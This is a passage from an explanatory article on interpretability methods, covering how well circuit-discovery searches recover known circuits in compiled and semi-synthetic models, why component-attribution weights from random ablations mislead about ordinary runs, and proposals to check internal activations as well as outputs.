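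Another of their results is more troubling for circuit discovery. One search method, which estimates each connection's effect with integrated gradients, found 25 to 30 different circuits in each of the ten semi-synthetic models. At most one circuit per model could be the known one, yet in every model the circuits it found gave the model's answer at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. The known circuits may have included some unneeded connections, because Geng and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of each known part. Even so, reproducing the model's answers on new prompts and with resampled values did not identify the mechanism that the makers had specified.

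Failure on a model with known workings is strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence in its favour. Miller and colleagues' search methods recovered a compiled circuit perfectly once the replacement value matched the reference. In Shi and colleagues' study, compiled circuits passed all the strict tests, but no learned circuit did. Compiled networks lack the backup heads, opposing parts and thousands of small influences that training produces. Semi-synthetic models are closer to ordinary ones, and trained models with planted hidden pathways, like Liu and Chen's, are closer still, but in each case the experimenters choose what kind of complication to include.

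### Predicting the next ablation

An explanation can predict the results of experiments very well without describing how the model normally works. Component attribution, a 2024 approach, aims to make such predictions. Researchers switch off many random sets of parts, record the output each time, and fit a formula that gives each part a weight. They then use the formula to predict the output when they switch off a new set.

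If we do this for the toy with u = +1, zero as the replacement value and all eight on/off combinations, the best linear formula is

y ≈ −2 + 2 × (P on) + 0.5 × (Q on) + 1 × (R on)

It accounts for 72% of the variation in y. But R gets a weight of 1 although it does nothing in an ordinary run, and Q gets a positive weight although it normally opposes the answer. The weights correctly average what the parts do across all the damaged networks, but most of those networks have little in common with the intact one. Switching off one part at a time gives 0 for P, −0.5 for Q and 0 for R, so the weights also depend on how many parts are off at once. This kind of prediction is useful for deciding which parts to delete, which is the task it fits, but it can be seriously misleading as an explanation of ordinary runs.

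### Checking the inside as well as the output

With P at zero, Q and R together reproduce the toy's output for u = +1, but Q's activation changes from −0.5 in the ordinary run to 1.5, and R's from 0 to 1. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, propose requiring a comparison of activations between the two runs. They call an explanation externally faithful if removing what it highlights changes the output as it should, and internally faithful if the test preserves the network's computational pathway.

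Zhang and Mcmillan studied removing pixels from pictures rather than switching off parts of a network. They searched directly for the pixel rankings that score best on a common test, which restores the most important pixels first and records how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the unrestricted search scored 0.729, while the best older method scored 0.487. But its maps looked like noise, and its altered pictures disturbed the network's activations about six times as much as those from restricted searches. On blank images, 92–98% of its attributions were spurious, compared with 0–0.4% for the restricted searches.

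During the search, the restrictions block changes that would push activations away from their values on the original picture. One version blocks only the problem that Khakzar and colleagues found in pruning, where neurons that were inactive on the original picture become active. It scored 0.566, still above the older methods.

Zhang and Mcmillan acknowledge that similar activations are only a proxy for the same pathway. Some large changes in activation make no difference to later parts, and Liu and Chen's in-range pathways kept every individual neuron within its normal range. A researcher can easily compare activations for a circuit by recording each remaining part's activation with the rest of the model on and again with it off. But this can't replace checking the output. If only P is on and Q is at its mean, P still outputs its normal 4 and nothing inside the circuit has changed, but y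 is 1 instead of 0.5.
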